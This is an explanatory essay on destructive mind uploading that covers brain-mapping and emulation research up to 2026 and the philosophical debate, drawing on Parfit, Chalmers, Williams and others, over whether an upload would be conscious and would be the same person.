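# Destructive mind uploading: whether it is good for the person, and whether an AI should decide

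## What destructive uploading is and what is in dispute

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind from a brain to a computer. In the version most writers discuss, technicians scan the person's brain in very fine detail and then run a computer model, called a whole brain emulation, that reproduces how that brain works. In destructive uploading, the scan destroys the living brain, and the original, meaning the biological human being, dies. The upload is the emulation that runs afterwards.

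The gerontologist George Martin discussed the idea in print as early as 1971, and in 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford, wrote a technical roadmap for it. No one has uploaded a human or any other mammal. Some people think the procedure would let a person outlive their body, while others think it would kill the person and create a replica that believes it is them.

### From living brain to running program

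The most likely methods for destructive uploading come from connectomics, the branch of neuroscience that maps which neurons connect to which. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) surveys them at length. An upload using these methods would go roughly as follows. Technicians preserve the brain's structure with chemicals. They then either embed the brain in resin and cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, or infuse it with a polymer that swells and enlarges the tissue. Microscopes photograph all of it. Software aligns the images and traces every nerve fibre from one image to the next, and human proofreaders correct the places where the software has split one neuron in two or merged two into one. The result is a connectome, a complete map of the neurons and the synapses between them.

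To turn a connectome into a running model, modellers have to write equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs and find the right numbers to put into them. Then they run the model and connect it to a robotic or simulated body that gives it sensory input and carries out its movements.

Fixing, slicing and swelling would each kill a living brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues call this kind of mapping inherently destructive. Mapping relies on these methods because tracing a neuron takes images in which each point covers about ten nanometres, and an ordinary light microscope cannot separate details closer than about 200 nanometres. Electron microscopes can, but only on very thin slices. Swelling the tissue enlarges the details enough for a light microscope to separate them, by up to twenty times according to Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Scanners that leave a living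 brain intact, such as functional MRI, cannot pick out single neurons, let alone synapses. Picking out single living neurons requires getting close to them, with electrodes that pierce the tissue or microscopes that look into a small exposed region. The best of these instruments follow about a million neurons in a mouse, or about 1 per cent of its brain. Researchers can also spend years imaging dead tissue.

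Destroying the brain also loses information that could make the copy more accurate. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, notes that a connectome leaves out the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. Researchers would like to measure such things in the living brain before they slice it. In a human-sized brain, they could record only a small fraction of the cells and would have to infer the rest from structure and chemical labels. Zanichelli and colleagues count that inference among the field's unsolved problems.

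They also distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which matters to anyone hoping to survive as an emulation. A simulation matches what a system does, while an emulation does so by reproducing the system's internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent a plausible answer. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

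### Destructive, non-destructive and gradual uploading

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes three forms of the procedure. One is destructive uploading, the slice-and-scan method above, which he notes many people expect to be feasible first. It could happen in stages, since a service might preserve a brain at death and leave the scanning to a later generation.

Non-destructive uploading makes the emulation while leaving the living brain intact, so two candidates for being the same person exist at once. It would need a scanner that can record neurons and synapses from outside the skull. Chalmers saw no near-term prospect of such a scanner, and the limits on recording from living brains suggest that this has not changed.

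In gradual replacement, the brain keeps working while artificial parts take over from biological ones. Chalmers imagines tiny robots, each of which attaches itself to one neuron, learns to imitate it and then takes its place, until no biological neuron remains. The biological brain is gone at the end of this process too, but there is no moment when a whole brain stops and a separate copy starts. Many people who would refuse the scanner find that difference decisive.

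Chalmers also mentions the possibility of reconstructing a mind from records such as letters and recordings. Under the definitions of Zanichelli and colleagues, most such attempts would produce simulations, for the same reason that the diary model does.

### The state of emulation in late 2026

The largest complete brain map so far is of a fruit fly. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps the wiring of an adult male's brain and nerve cord together. The preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), reports 166,691 neurons. According to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, by MRC LMB, a Cambridge laboratory that took part, the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with software doing much of the tracing.

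Six months earlier, the startup Eon Systems had announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows a virtual insect walking, cleaning its head with its forelegs, turning towards a smell and eating. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that the brain model was based on work that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. The new part was the model's connection to a simulated body, and Eon had not yet released that part.

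*Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains which parts of that model were measured in a fly. The wiring and the number of contacts between cells were measured. Another program predicted whether each synapse excites or inhibits. The firing threshold, time constant and membrane resistance are the same for every neuron, because nobody can measure them cell by cell. Mineault adds that a single constant, which the modellers tuned by trial and error, converts the number of contacts into the strength of a connection.

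Although the model is crude, switching on its sugar-tasting neurons sends activity through the network to the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis. Experiments on living flies confirmed some of the model's predictions about the cells in between, but not others. Schons notes that most of the virtual brain stayed silent during the feeding test, and that the model did not learn, fly or court.

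After the release of the male connectome, hobbyists connected it to video games, and Mineault felt obliged to write that "we have not uploaded flies". In most of the demonstrations whose code he could find, signals did not run from sensation through the connectome to movement. One demonstration appears to show a fly playing a rhythm game, but its creator conceded that the program had overlearned a single track and made little use of what the fly saw. According to Schons, a real emulation would need four things: the wiring, accurate neural activity, the influence of hormones and non-neuronal cells, and connections that change with experience. No existing model of any animal has all four, including models of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Researchers have recorded only about half of those neurons at once.

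A mouse brain has some 70 million neurons. The largest piece anyone has densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The next target, ten cubic millimetres, is 2 or 3 per cent of the brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that for a whole mouse brain, imaging would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading $7–21 billion, and that the work would take up to 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* puts the proofreading at roughly 100,000 person-years. Schons now thinks that about $100 million and five years could be enough, though elsewhere in the same essay he says the low hundreds of millions. He relies on tissue expansion, protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own colour, and a tracing program from Google that reduces proofreading about eightyfold. No one has yet reconstructed a whole mouse brain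 with these methods, so his estimates are projections from small volumes.

Emulating a brain takes more than mapping it. Schons guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation will cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, but he allows that it could cost ten times as much and take ten years longer. His optimistic estimate for a human emulation is the late 2040s, at tens of billions of dollars, with a possible delay of another 20 to 50 years. Eon has said that it plans to emulate a mouse within two years. A large American public project hopes to have scanned a thirtieth of a mouse brain by around then, and on present evidence Eon's schedule is hard to believe.

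In 2024 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer. The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed and covered about five minutes of biological time. The group guessed at the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. Such a scan cannot show individual connections, so the simulation was not an upload of that author. Schons expects even the first real emulations to be generic brains, built from many people's data and without any one person's memories. His dates are for these generic emulations, and uploading a particular person is harder.

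### Four questions

Even if the engineering works, there is still the question of whether the person survives. Chalmers divides this into whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be the same person. Anyone who has to act faces two more questions, which are whether uploading is good for the person who undergoes it and who may decide that it should go ahead. Arguments about uploading often shift from one of these four questions to another, and an example shows why they should be kept separate.

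A clinic scans Anna, who is forty and healthy, while she sleeps. An upload wakes with her memories and asks for her children. Whether the upload is conscious is in dispute. Functionalists, who hold that a mind depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of, would expect it to be conscious, while those who think consciousness is essentially biological would deny it. Even if the upload is conscious, it is not necessarily Anna. Chalmers illustrates this with a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of himself. The duplicate has the same kind of conscious life as he has, but if someone kills Chalmers and spares the duplicate, Chalmers still dies.

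Even if the upload is Anna, uploading may have been bad for her. She had perhaps forty years ahead of her in a body, among people she could touch, and she now lives on hardware whose owner can pause, copy or alter her. Even if her new life is better by any measure she would accept, the clinic wronged her by uploading her without asking, just as a surgeon wrongs an unwilling patient by operating, even when the operation succeeds.

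A "no" about consciousness or identity settles more than a "yes". If the upload is not conscious, nobody is there to enjoy the new life, and the case for uploading largely collapses. A "no" about identity is less decisive, because someone who agrees with Derek Parfit that identity is not what matters in survival might accept uploading while denying that they will be the one who wakes.

In medicine, the decision usually belongs to the patient, once the doctor has explained the facts. But with destructive uploading, experts disagree about the most important fact, whether the patient will survive, and no later observation would obviously settle it. The upload would report that it survived whichever of the views below is correct. A relative, a legislature or an advanced AI deciding in the patient's place would face the same uncertainty.

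### What makes someone the same person

Philosophers distinguish being exactly alike from being one and the same. Chalmers and his twin are exactly alike, but they are two people. Theories of personal identity are attempts to explain what makes a person at one time one and the same as a person at another.

The psychological view, which descends from John Locke, holds that a person's survival consists in overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character, in which each day's mental life grows out of the previous day's. Chalmers expects its supporters to lean towards counting destructive uploading as survival if they accept that an upload can be conscious.

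On the pattern view, a person is a pattern of information or organisation that a brain happens to carry, and the person exists wherever the pattern does. The roboticist Hans Moravec defended this view in *Mind Children* (1988), and it is common among people who want to be uploaded. It resembles the psychological view, but many psychological theorists require later mental states to arise from earlier ones in the right way, while pure pattern theorists require only that the pattern be the same.

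According to the biological view, or animalism, each of us is a living organism and ceases to exist when that organism dies. Chalmers groups this view with the theory that a person survives only if at least their brain survives intact. On either view, destructive uploading kills the original person, and even a flawless, conscious upload would be someone new.

Others hold that being the same person is a further fact beyond any facts about body or psychology. Some of them identify this fact with the persistence of an immaterial soul. A scan records only physical structure, so it could not show whether the soul had moved to the upload, and this view by itself does not imply that the person would survive or die.

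Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, from *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), holds that a person survives as whichever later being continues them most closely, provided that being is close enough and no other is equally close. On this view, the upload would be the original person after a destructive scan but not after a non-destructive one, because the living brain would be the closer continuer. Critics find it odd that a person's survival as an upload should depend on what happens to a separate body.

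Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive destructive uploading, but says he is unsure enough to hesitate before undergoing it. Everyday experience does not help him much, because a person's body, brain, memories and character normally continue together from one day to the next. The rival theories therefore give the same answer about almost everyone who has ever lived, and philosophers have had to look for cases in which some of these things continue without the others.

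## A teletransporter that destroys the traveller's body

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a machine that sends people to Mars at the speed of light. The traveller steps into a cubicle on Earth, presses a button and loses consciousness. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. The record takes three minutes to reach Mars by radio, and a second machine there builds a brain and body exactly like his out of new matter. About an hour after the traveller pressed the button, someone wakes up on Mars who remembers pressing it. He even has the cut on his lip from the traveller's shave that morning.

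Parfit calls the person on Mars the replica. Some readers think the replica is the traveller and the machine is a fast way to travel. Others think the traveller dies when he presses the button, and that the replica is someone new who has his memories. The traveller is nervous, but calms down when he remembers that his wife has often used the machine and is well. This should not reassure him, because his wife's replica would feel just as well even if the machine had killed her.

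The replica has an ordinary human brain, so hardly anyone would doubt that he is conscious. As Chalmers points out, the teletransporter preserves a person's physical organisation, while uploading preserves only the functional organisation, in a different material. People who think the traveller dies will therefore usually think that uploading kills too, but those who think he survives still have to show that an upload would be conscious.

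Some philosophers doubt that such stories teach us anything. W. V. Quine objected that words have only the force our past needs gave them, so we can't use them to work out what "the same person" requires in unprecedented circumstances. Parfit replies that the stories provoke strong beliefs in most of us, and that these beliefs are about ourselves, not about words. Quine's objection would also be little help to someone who had to decide whether to accept a brain scan.

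### The branch line

In the second part of Parfit's story, the traveller, who has made many trips, presses the button again but stays awake. An attendant explains that the new scanner records people without destroying them, and that in an hour he can talk to himself on Mars over the intercom. He then learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within days, while the replica is healthy. When the two speak, the replica tries to console him by saying that he loves the traveller's wife, will help to bring up the children, and will finish the book the traveller is writing.

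Parfit calls this the branch-line case because the traveller, who will soon die, is on the branch line, while his replica, who will live on Mars for another forty years, is on the main line. They seem to be two people, since they can talk to each other and one feels nothing when the other pinches himself. If the replica is someone else, it is natural to think that the traveller's prospect is almost as bad as ordinary death.

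The branch-line case leads to an argument that the traveller dies in the simple case as well:

1. While the traveller is alive on Earth, the replica on Mars is not him.
2. Destroying the traveller's body on Earth cannot make the replica him, because it changes nothing about the replica or how the machine made him.
3. So when the scanner destroys the traveller at once, the replica is not him, and the traveller has died.

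The second step is persuasive because the two versions of the story differ only in what happens on Earth. In both, the same signal reaches Mars and the same machine builds the same body. We can also shorten the traveller's last days on Earth to an hour, and then to a second, and this doesn't seem to change who is on Mars.

Chalmers applies this reasoning to uploading. Suppose technicians upload Dave without harming him, leaving two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. DigiDave presumably has some rights, but it is natural to think that Dave's possessions and friends still belong with BioDave, because BioDave is Dave. Chalmers presents an argument for the pessimistic view whose first premise is that DigiDave is not Dave in this case. The second premise is that if DigiDave is not Dave when the biological brain survives, he is not Dave when the scan destroys it. It follows from these premises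 that Dave does not survive destructive uploading as DigiDave.

The argument is valid, so anyone who expects to wake up as the upload has to reject one of its two premises. Someone who accepts both and still wants to be uploaded has to explain why the conclusion is not a reason to refuse.

### Could the person be both, or whichever one is left?

One way to reject the first premise is to say that Dave is both BioDave and DigiDave, but this implies that BioDave and DigiDave are the same person as each other. BioDave may be eating lunch while DigiDave, on a server, is worrying about his legal status, and neither knows what the other is thinking. Chalmers finds it hard to accept that they are one person, and few philosophers would disagree.

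On Nozick's closest-continuer theory, the first premise is true and the second is false. The traveller's closest continuer is the man on Earth in the branch-line case and the replica in the simple case. The theory therefore fits the reactions of people who would happily use the old machine but would be horrified to find themselves on the branch line.

Parfit uses an example to strengthen the objection that a person's survival should not depend on a separate body. It targets a theory similar to Nozick's, on which psychological continuity makes someone the same person as long as it does not branch. The teletransporter's signal reaches Mars and a replica wakes up there. On this theory, the replica is the traveller. But the signal has also reached Io, one of Jupiter's moons, where scientists later build a second replica. The theory implies that when the second replica wakes up, the traveller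 ceases to exist and a new person begins to exist in the body on Mars. Nobody on Mars notices, including the person in that body. Nozick's theory has a similar consequence for uploading. If a technician starts one copy of Dave's scan, Dave survives, but if the technician starts two identical copies at the same moment, he does not.

A defender can reply that many facts about us depend on other people. For example, whether a runner wins a race depends on how fast the others run. But losing a race doesn't kill the runner, whereas on the defender's view the second replica ends somebody's life from hundreds of millions of kilometres away.

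Bernard Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, objects that this way of thinking suits legal disputes but not fear about one's own future. A court deciding who owns a piece of property after a confusing series of changes can reasonably give it to the best claimant available. But if I am afraid of what will happen to a certain person tomorrow, it makes no sense to tell me to stop because someone elsewhere now has a better claim to my name. Parfit reports that Williams, in other work, turned this into a general requirement that whether a future person is me must depend only on the relation between us, never on what happens to others. Closest-continuer theorists have to reject that requirement.

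### Dividing one person into two

Parfit himself agrees that on the branch line the replica is someone else and the traveller will soon be dead. But he thinks this is much less bad than it sounds, and claims that "being destroyed and Replicated is about as good as ordinary survival". His main argument for separating survival from what makes it valuable uses an imaginary operation, usually called fission, in which surgeons divide a brain.

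He builds up to the operation in stages. Suppose a man's body is failing and his identical twin's brain is dead, so surgeons put the man's brain into his twin's body. Most people would say the man has survived with a new body, much as patients do with a new heart. People have also survived strokes and injuries that disabled an entire hemisphere of the brain. So the man should also survive if the surgeons transplant one hemisphere and destroy the other, provided either half could do the work of both. Now suppose he is one of triplets and the surgeons transplant both halves, one into each brother's body. Two people wake up, each with his memories and character, and each believes he is the man who went to sleep.

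It is hard to say what has happened to the original man. If he is one of the two, something must make him that one rather than the other, but the halves were exactly alike. If he is both, the consequences are strange. One person could live at opposite ends of the Earth at once for years, then play tennis against himself without knowing it. If he is neither, he has died, and Parfit asks how two successful transplants could be a failure when either one alone would have saved him.

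He concludes that the best description is that the man is neither of them, because one person cannot be two. But he thinks the man has little reason to mind. The man's relation to each of the two contains everything that would have been survival if the other had not woken up. Parfit puts this as a formula:

PI = R + U

PI is personal identity. R is psychological connectedness or continuity, "with the right kind of cause". Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of these links. U is the fact that R holds between the person and only one future person.

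In fission R holds and U does not. Parfit argues that U cannot account for much of the value of survival, because it concerns only whether somebody else exists and makes no difference to the relation between the man and either successor. Nearly all the value must then come from R. Treating fission as death would be like refusing a drug that doubled your remaining years, on the ground that taking it would kill you. The only difference is that in fission the extra years run side by side. Parfit allows that fission might be slightly worse than ordinary survival, since both successors would love the same woman and want to write the same book. It might also be slightly better, since a man who wanted to be both a novelist and a philosopher could leave one career to each successor.

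Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply to the pessimistic argument is to treat non-destructive uploading as fission. On this reply, Dave survives, in the sense that matters, as both BioDave and DigiDave, although he is identical to neither. But in Parfit's operation each brother receives half of the original brain, whereas BioDave has all of it and DigiDave has none. Chalmers notes that if both still count equally as Dave's survivors, it is hard to say why only one of them should keep Dave's rights.

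### From half a brain to a replica

Every stage of the fission argument involves some surviving brain tissue. Since none survives the teletransporter, Parfit needs a separate claim about causes to extend the argument to it. He distinguishes three versions of the psychological view. On the narrow version, psychological continuity counts only if it has its normal cause, which includes the continued existence of the brain. On the wide version, any reliable cause is enough, and on the widest, any cause is. The replica is the traveller on the two wider versions but not on the narrow one. Parfit thinks we need not choose between them, because even if an abnormal cause does not provide identity, it provides something just as good.

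He supports this with a comparison to artificial eyes. A lens and a small computer could send signals down a blind person's optic nerve and give her experiences just like those of normal sight. We might argue about whether she is really seeing, but what she has is as good as seeing. This comparison is the weakest part of the case for uploading, because nobody doubts that the woman with the artificial eyes is the same woman who was blind, so we can compare her experience before and after. With the teletransporter, the dispute is about whether the person who has the experiences afterwards is the person who had them before.

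Someone could therefore accept everything Parfit says about fission and still refuse the scanner, by holding that R matters only when the original living brain sustains it. They would have to explain why that tissue matters, since the replica has the same memories, plans and affections without it, and most of us do not care about our brain cells for their own sake.

The branch line raises another difficulty, because the replica never inherits the thoughts and feelings of the traveller's last days. The scanner recorded the traveller when he pressed the button, so the replica is continuous with the man he was then and not, or not in the same way, with the man who is now dying. Parfit compares this to taking a sleeping pill that works after an hour and wipes out all memory of the second half of that hour. During that half hour, you are related to the person who will wake up roughly as the dying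 traveller is related to his replica, yet you do not think you are about to die. But a critic can say that you stay calm because you know you are the one who will wake up.

Parfit also relies on reductionism, the view that a person's existence consists in nothing more than a brain and body and a series of connected physical and mental events. If each of us were a soul, there would be a fact about whether that soul had gone to Mars, and the traveller would have good reason to care about it. Parfit thinks this idea is coherent, and he describes evidence that could have supported it. He imagines a Japanese woman who remembers living as a Celtic warrior in the Bronze Age and tells archaeologists where she buried a bracelet shaped like two fighting dragons. They find it in ground that nobody has disturbed for 2,000 years. If most people could do this, we would have reason to believe that something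 other than the brain carries memory from one life to another, but we have no such evidence. Parfit also points to patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons have disconnected, and he takes these cases to show that one stream of consciousness can become two.

If reductionism is true, there may be nothing left to find out about the simple case. Parfit compares it to a club that stops meeting, after which some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If the old rules do not cover this, someone who knows everything about the members and their meetings knows everything there is to know. Parfit calls whether it is "the same club" an empty question, because the possible answers only describe the same events differently. He thinks whether the traveller wakes up on Mars is an empty question in the same way.

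Parfit (1987) later gave the same verdict on the branch line in *A response*, and noted that his view of the self is close to a Buddhist one. But "about as good as ordinary survival" is only a comparison, and it would also be true if ordinary survival were worth less than we suppose. *Reasons and Persons* discusses Parfit's "extreme claim" that without some deep further fact about identity, nobody has any reason to be specially concerned about their own future. Parfit had found no argument that refuted either this claim or the more moderate claim that R does give us such a reason. If the extreme claim is true, the traveller has no special reason to fear the scanner, but someone hoping to outlive their body also has no special reason to want an upload.

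### The animal that stays behind

On the biological view, which Eric Olson defended in *The Human Animal* (1997), the traveller is an animal and the scanner kills it, so Olson can conclude that the traveller dies without relying on the branch line. His main argument for this view starts from the fact that there is a human animal wherever there is a human person. One is sitting in your chair now. It has a working brain, so it presumably thinks. If you were something other than that animal, there would be two thinkers in the chair, and you would have no way of knowing which you were. Olson concludes that you are the animal.

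He would therefore reject the first stages of the fission argument when surgeons move only the upper brain, the part we think and remember with. An organism can stay alive without its upper brain, just as it can without a kidney. So the patient stays behind, alive but mindless, and someone else wakes up with the patient's memories. This is the main objection to the biological view, because most people who imagine the operation think they would go where their thoughts and memories go.

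Olson makes the biological view easier to accept by allowing that practical concern need not follow identity. You might have reason to care about the person who received your upper brain in much the way you care about yourself, even though that person was not you. But this makes the view less useful to opponents of uploading. If the view is correct, the traveller dies when he presses the button. Parfit could agree that the animal dies and still say that what matters in survival continues on Mars. To show that the traveller should refuse to press the button, the opponent also needs a reason to think that the animal's death matters.

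### What it makes sense to fear

Williams's paper offers such a reason. He first imagines a machine that gives A's memories and character to B's body, and B's to A's body. Before using it, the experimenter tells both men that one body will afterwards receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured, and asks each man to choose selfishly which gets which. Suppose A asks for the money to go to B's body, but the experimenter tortures that body anyway. The victim will remember being A and complain that this is not what he chose. Seen from outside, the two men seem to have swapped bodies, and A seems to have been wise to request the money for B's body.

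Williams then retells half of the story from the victim's point of view. Someone who has you in his power says that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that by then you will have forgotten this conversation and everything else, and will have false memories of a different past. Finally, he says that he will copy those memories from another living person's brain. Williams thinks none of this would remove your fear, because losing your mind before the torture is one more thing to dread. Yet this is what happened to A in the first version, where it seemed that A should worry about the other body.

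Williams describes a series of cases to find out where the fear might stop, starting with amnesia alone and adding one change at a time. In the fifth case, the experimenter copies B's memories and character into A's brain and leaves B as he was. Nobody would say that B is now in A's body, since B is standing beside it, and it still seems that A should fear what will happen to his own body. The sixth case, the full swap, differs only in that B's brain also receives A's memories. Williams argues that if A was right to be afraid in the fifth case, something that happens in another man's head cannot make him wrong in the sixth. This is the same idea as the second step of the argument against the teletransporter.

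In Williams's two versions of the case, people identify with their bodies when they look at it from the inside, and with their minds when they look at it from the outside. Williams noticed that this is the opposite of what we might expect. According to *Williams on the Self and the Future* (Ninan, 2021), much of the later discussion has been about how to interpret this result.

The argument is weaker against uploading than it first appears, because Williams's victim has a living body to fear for and a destructive scan leaves none. At most, Williams shows that future pain can be mine even if I keep none of my memories, which leaves open whether the pain of a replica with all my memories would be mine. He even grants that if a device stored the information in a man's brain while surgeons repaired or renewed the brain, and then put the information back, it would be an exaggeration to insist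 that the man could not have his old memories. But anyone who thinks concern for the future must follow memory and character still has to explain why the threatened man should feel no relief when told he will lose both. Williams concluded only that a selfish A should perhaps pass the pain to B's body, and he called that choice risky.

Parfit answers Williams with his own series of cases. In the first case, surgeons do nothing to him. In each later case, they replace a few more of his cells with cells like those of Greta Garbo at thirty, so that he loses some of his memories and features and gains some of hers. In the last, they destroy his whole brain and body and build a replica of Garbo from new matter. Parfit cannot be said to survive every change, as the person in Williams's series could, because the woman in the last case has no connection with him.

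That leaves two possibilities. There may be a sharp line somewhere in the series, where replacing a few more cells and changing one more trait would kill Parfit, even though nobody could ever discover where the line is. Or the question "Will that person be me?" may have no answer in some of the middle cases. Parfit finds the sharp line harder to believe in and accepts that the question sometimes has no answer.

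Williams had already described the problem with that option. Suppose you learn that someone will be in agony tomorrow and that there is no fact about whether it will be you. You cannot respond with half the fear, since the person in agony will feel all of the pain, but full fear and no fear also seem wrong. Parfit concedes that his view is very hard to believe when we imagine ourselves in this position, but he thinks it is true. If he is right, a traveller who knows everything that will happen on Earth and on Mars has nothing further to learn about whether he is going to die.

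## Replacing a brain neuron by neuron, compared with scanning and copying it

The teletransporter destroys a whole brain in a moment, while gradual replacement swaps out one cell at a time as the patient stays awake. If people can survive gradual replacement, it is harder to explain why they would die in the teletransporter.

Suppose surgeons replace one of Dave's neurons with a tiny device that receives and sends the same signals. Dave does not notice, just as people do not notice the neurons they lose all the time. The surgeons then replace the rest one by one. When they have replaced 1 per cent of his neurons, that is already more than 800 million cells. Halfway through, his thinking depends as much on silicon as on tissue, and signals cross between the two many times during a single sentence. In the end he has no neurons left. If every device works, Dave behaves throughout exactly as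 he would have without the surgery, and he says he is conscious whenever anyone asks.

His answers do not settle whether he is still conscious at the end, or whether the person answering is still Dave.

### Could experience fade without anyone noticing?

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, uses this operation to argue that a system's functional organisation determines its conscious experience. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red.) He supposes, for the sake of argument, that the silicon-brained Dave has no experience at all, and tries to show that this leads somewhere unbelievable:

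1. A chain of intermediate brains connects the original Dave with the silicon one. Each differs from the next by a single neuron, and all have the same functional organisation.
2. If the last brain has no experience, then somewhere along the chain experience either stops suddenly or fades away.
3. It does not stop suddenly, because then one neuron would make the difference between a full conscious life and none.
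4. It does not fade, because then a clear-headed person would be badly wrong about what he was experiencing at that moment.
5. So the last brain is conscious.

Chalmers supports the third step by noting that surgeons could replace the supposedly crucial neuron in ten smaller pieces. Experience would then either fade as the pieces were replaced or depend entirely on one small piece of a single cell.

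Critics mostly attack the fourth step. If Dave is at a basketball game when the surgeons are halfway through, and his experience has half faded, the red shirts may look greyish to him and the roar of the crowd may be a faint hum. Yet he cheers the bright shirts, covers his ears, and shows every sign of believing that the game is as vivid as ever. People can be wrong about their own experience, and some patients who go blind after damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see. But those patients also walk into furniture and make up excuses for it, so their thinking is impaired as well as their sight, while Dave's thinking is intact.

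In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle imagined a patient who notices, to his horror, that he is going blind as chips replace his neurons. He tries to say so, but hears himself say, beyond his control, that he sees a red object. However, every part of his brain that could produce the thought "I am going blind" is doing just what it would have done before the surgery, so he cannot have that thought unless thoughts can change while everything the brain does stays the same.

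A better objection is that Dave's testimony is worthless, because the chips would make him say that all is well whether or not it was. The same problem limits the philosopher Susan Schneider's Chip Test, which she and Joseph Corabi describe in a chapter of Clowes, Gärtner and Hipólito's *The Mind-Technology Problem* (2021). In the test, surgeons put a chip into a part of the brain responsible for consciousness and find out whether the patient's experience suffers. If silicon chips kept failing, and chips made of carbon nanotubes and graphene failed too, that would suggest that these materials cannot support experience. But the patient can report a loss only if the chip changes what the brain does, so a chip that perfectly copied what the missing neurons did would pass the test even if it supported no experience.

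Chalmers can accept this, because his argument relies on the claim that a rational person cannot be completely wrong about his own experience, and does not use Dave's reports as evidence. Anyone who thinks that experience depends on the material has to deny that claim, accept a sudden disappearance, or find a position between the two. The philosopher Mogensen tries the third option in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. He suggests that consciousness may have vague boundaries and depend on brain activity as a whole. Dave's entire experience could then pass through a stage where there was no fact about whether he had it, without ever growing dim. This avoids the deluded man at the basketball game, but such a stage is as hard to imagine from the inside as the middle cases in Parfit's series.

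A silicon brain might also be conscious but have different experiences, so that ripe tomatoes looked blue to it. In reply, Chalmers imagines that Dave has both a neural circuit and its silicon copy in his head, with a switch between them. If the two produced different experiences, someone could flick the switch back and forth while Dave looked at a tomato, and it would change between red and blue for him without his noticing. Chalmers finds this no easier to believe than fading. He concludes that consciousness is an organisational invariant, meaning that any two systems with the same fine-grained organisation have the same experiences.

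### Searle, integrated information and the living body

Searle's best-known argument, in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), is against the idea that running the right program is enough for a mind. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room, following an English rulebook for answering strings of Chinese characters with other strings. People outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of it. Searle then adapted the example to brain emulation by having the man open and close valves in a network of water pipes that copies, connection by connection, the firing of neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understood anything. He also compared simulating a mind to simulating a rainstorm, which nobody expects to get them wet.

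Functionalists answer that the man in the Chinese room is only one component of the system, and that no single neuron understands Chinese either. Chalmers responds to the objection that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet by pointing out that a simulated computer really is a computer. A simulation keeps the properties that depend only on organisation and loses those, such as wetness, that depend on the material. The replacement argument gives a reason to put consciousness in the first group, whereas the water pipe example is persuasive mostly because the machine is so strange. Searle held that brains produce consciousness much as stomachs produce digestion, and that a material other than neurons could do it if it had the same causal powers. It is fair to ask what those powers are, since in Dave's case they make no difference to any signal that one cell sends to another.

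The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives a more definite answer. It equates consciousness with phi, the degree to which the physical parts of a system affect one another as a single whole. In an ordinary digital computer, each transistor directly affects only a few others, and the machine divides into many small pieces with very little phi, whatever program it runs. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch conclude that a perfect emulation of a human brain on such a machine would experience next to nothing. A device whose physical parts affected one another as neurons do could still be conscious.

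The theory therefore distinguishes two versions of the operation that Chalmers treats alike. If the devices sit in Dave's skull and connect to one another as his neurons did, he may remain conscious. If they only relay signals to an outside computer that does the processing, he would gradually lose his experience. The second version is closer to what most people mean by uploading. Functionalists can object that this makes Dave the deluded man of the fourth step, and defenders of the theory have to accept that it does. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that the theory also assigns enormous phi to some simple grids of logic gates that do nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such grids would be conscious, which critics regard as a good reason to reject the theory.

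The neuroscientist Anil Seth ties consciousness to life. On his version of biological naturalism, brains evolved to keep bodies alive, and our most basic feelings come from the brain's predictions about bodily states such as heartbeat, temperature and blood chemistry. He doubts that what a neuron computes can be separated from what it is, the way a program can be separated from the laptop running it. A functionalist could propose emulating the body too, including its chemistry and its risk of dying. Seth would reply that a simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive, much as Searle argued that a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet.

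Every conscious being we know of is alive, which gives Seth's view some support. But we have never encountered a nonliving thing organised like a human brain, so we cannot tell from experience whether it is life or the organisation that matters. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *How to resist the fading qualia argument* gives another reason to doubt that it is life. An emulated brain would form the same beliefs about its own experience as the original, by the same steps. If those beliefs were true only of the original, the steps would not explain why the original was right, and its being right would look like a coincidence.

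### Cells are not planks

In *The Cyborg Myth*, the systems biologist Jaeger (2026) thinks that the replacement story wrongly treats neurons like the planks in the Ship of Theseus, the ancient puzzle about a ship whose owners replaced its rotten planks one by one until none of the original wood remained. A new plank can do exactly what the old one did because a plank has a fixed shape and a known job, but neurons build and repair themselves, respond to hormones and to cells that are not neurons, and change what they can do over time. Jaeger argues that nobody could list all of a neuron's functions, even in principle. Saying that a device "does the same job" therefore assumes that the job is passing on electrical spikes, which is the point in dispute.

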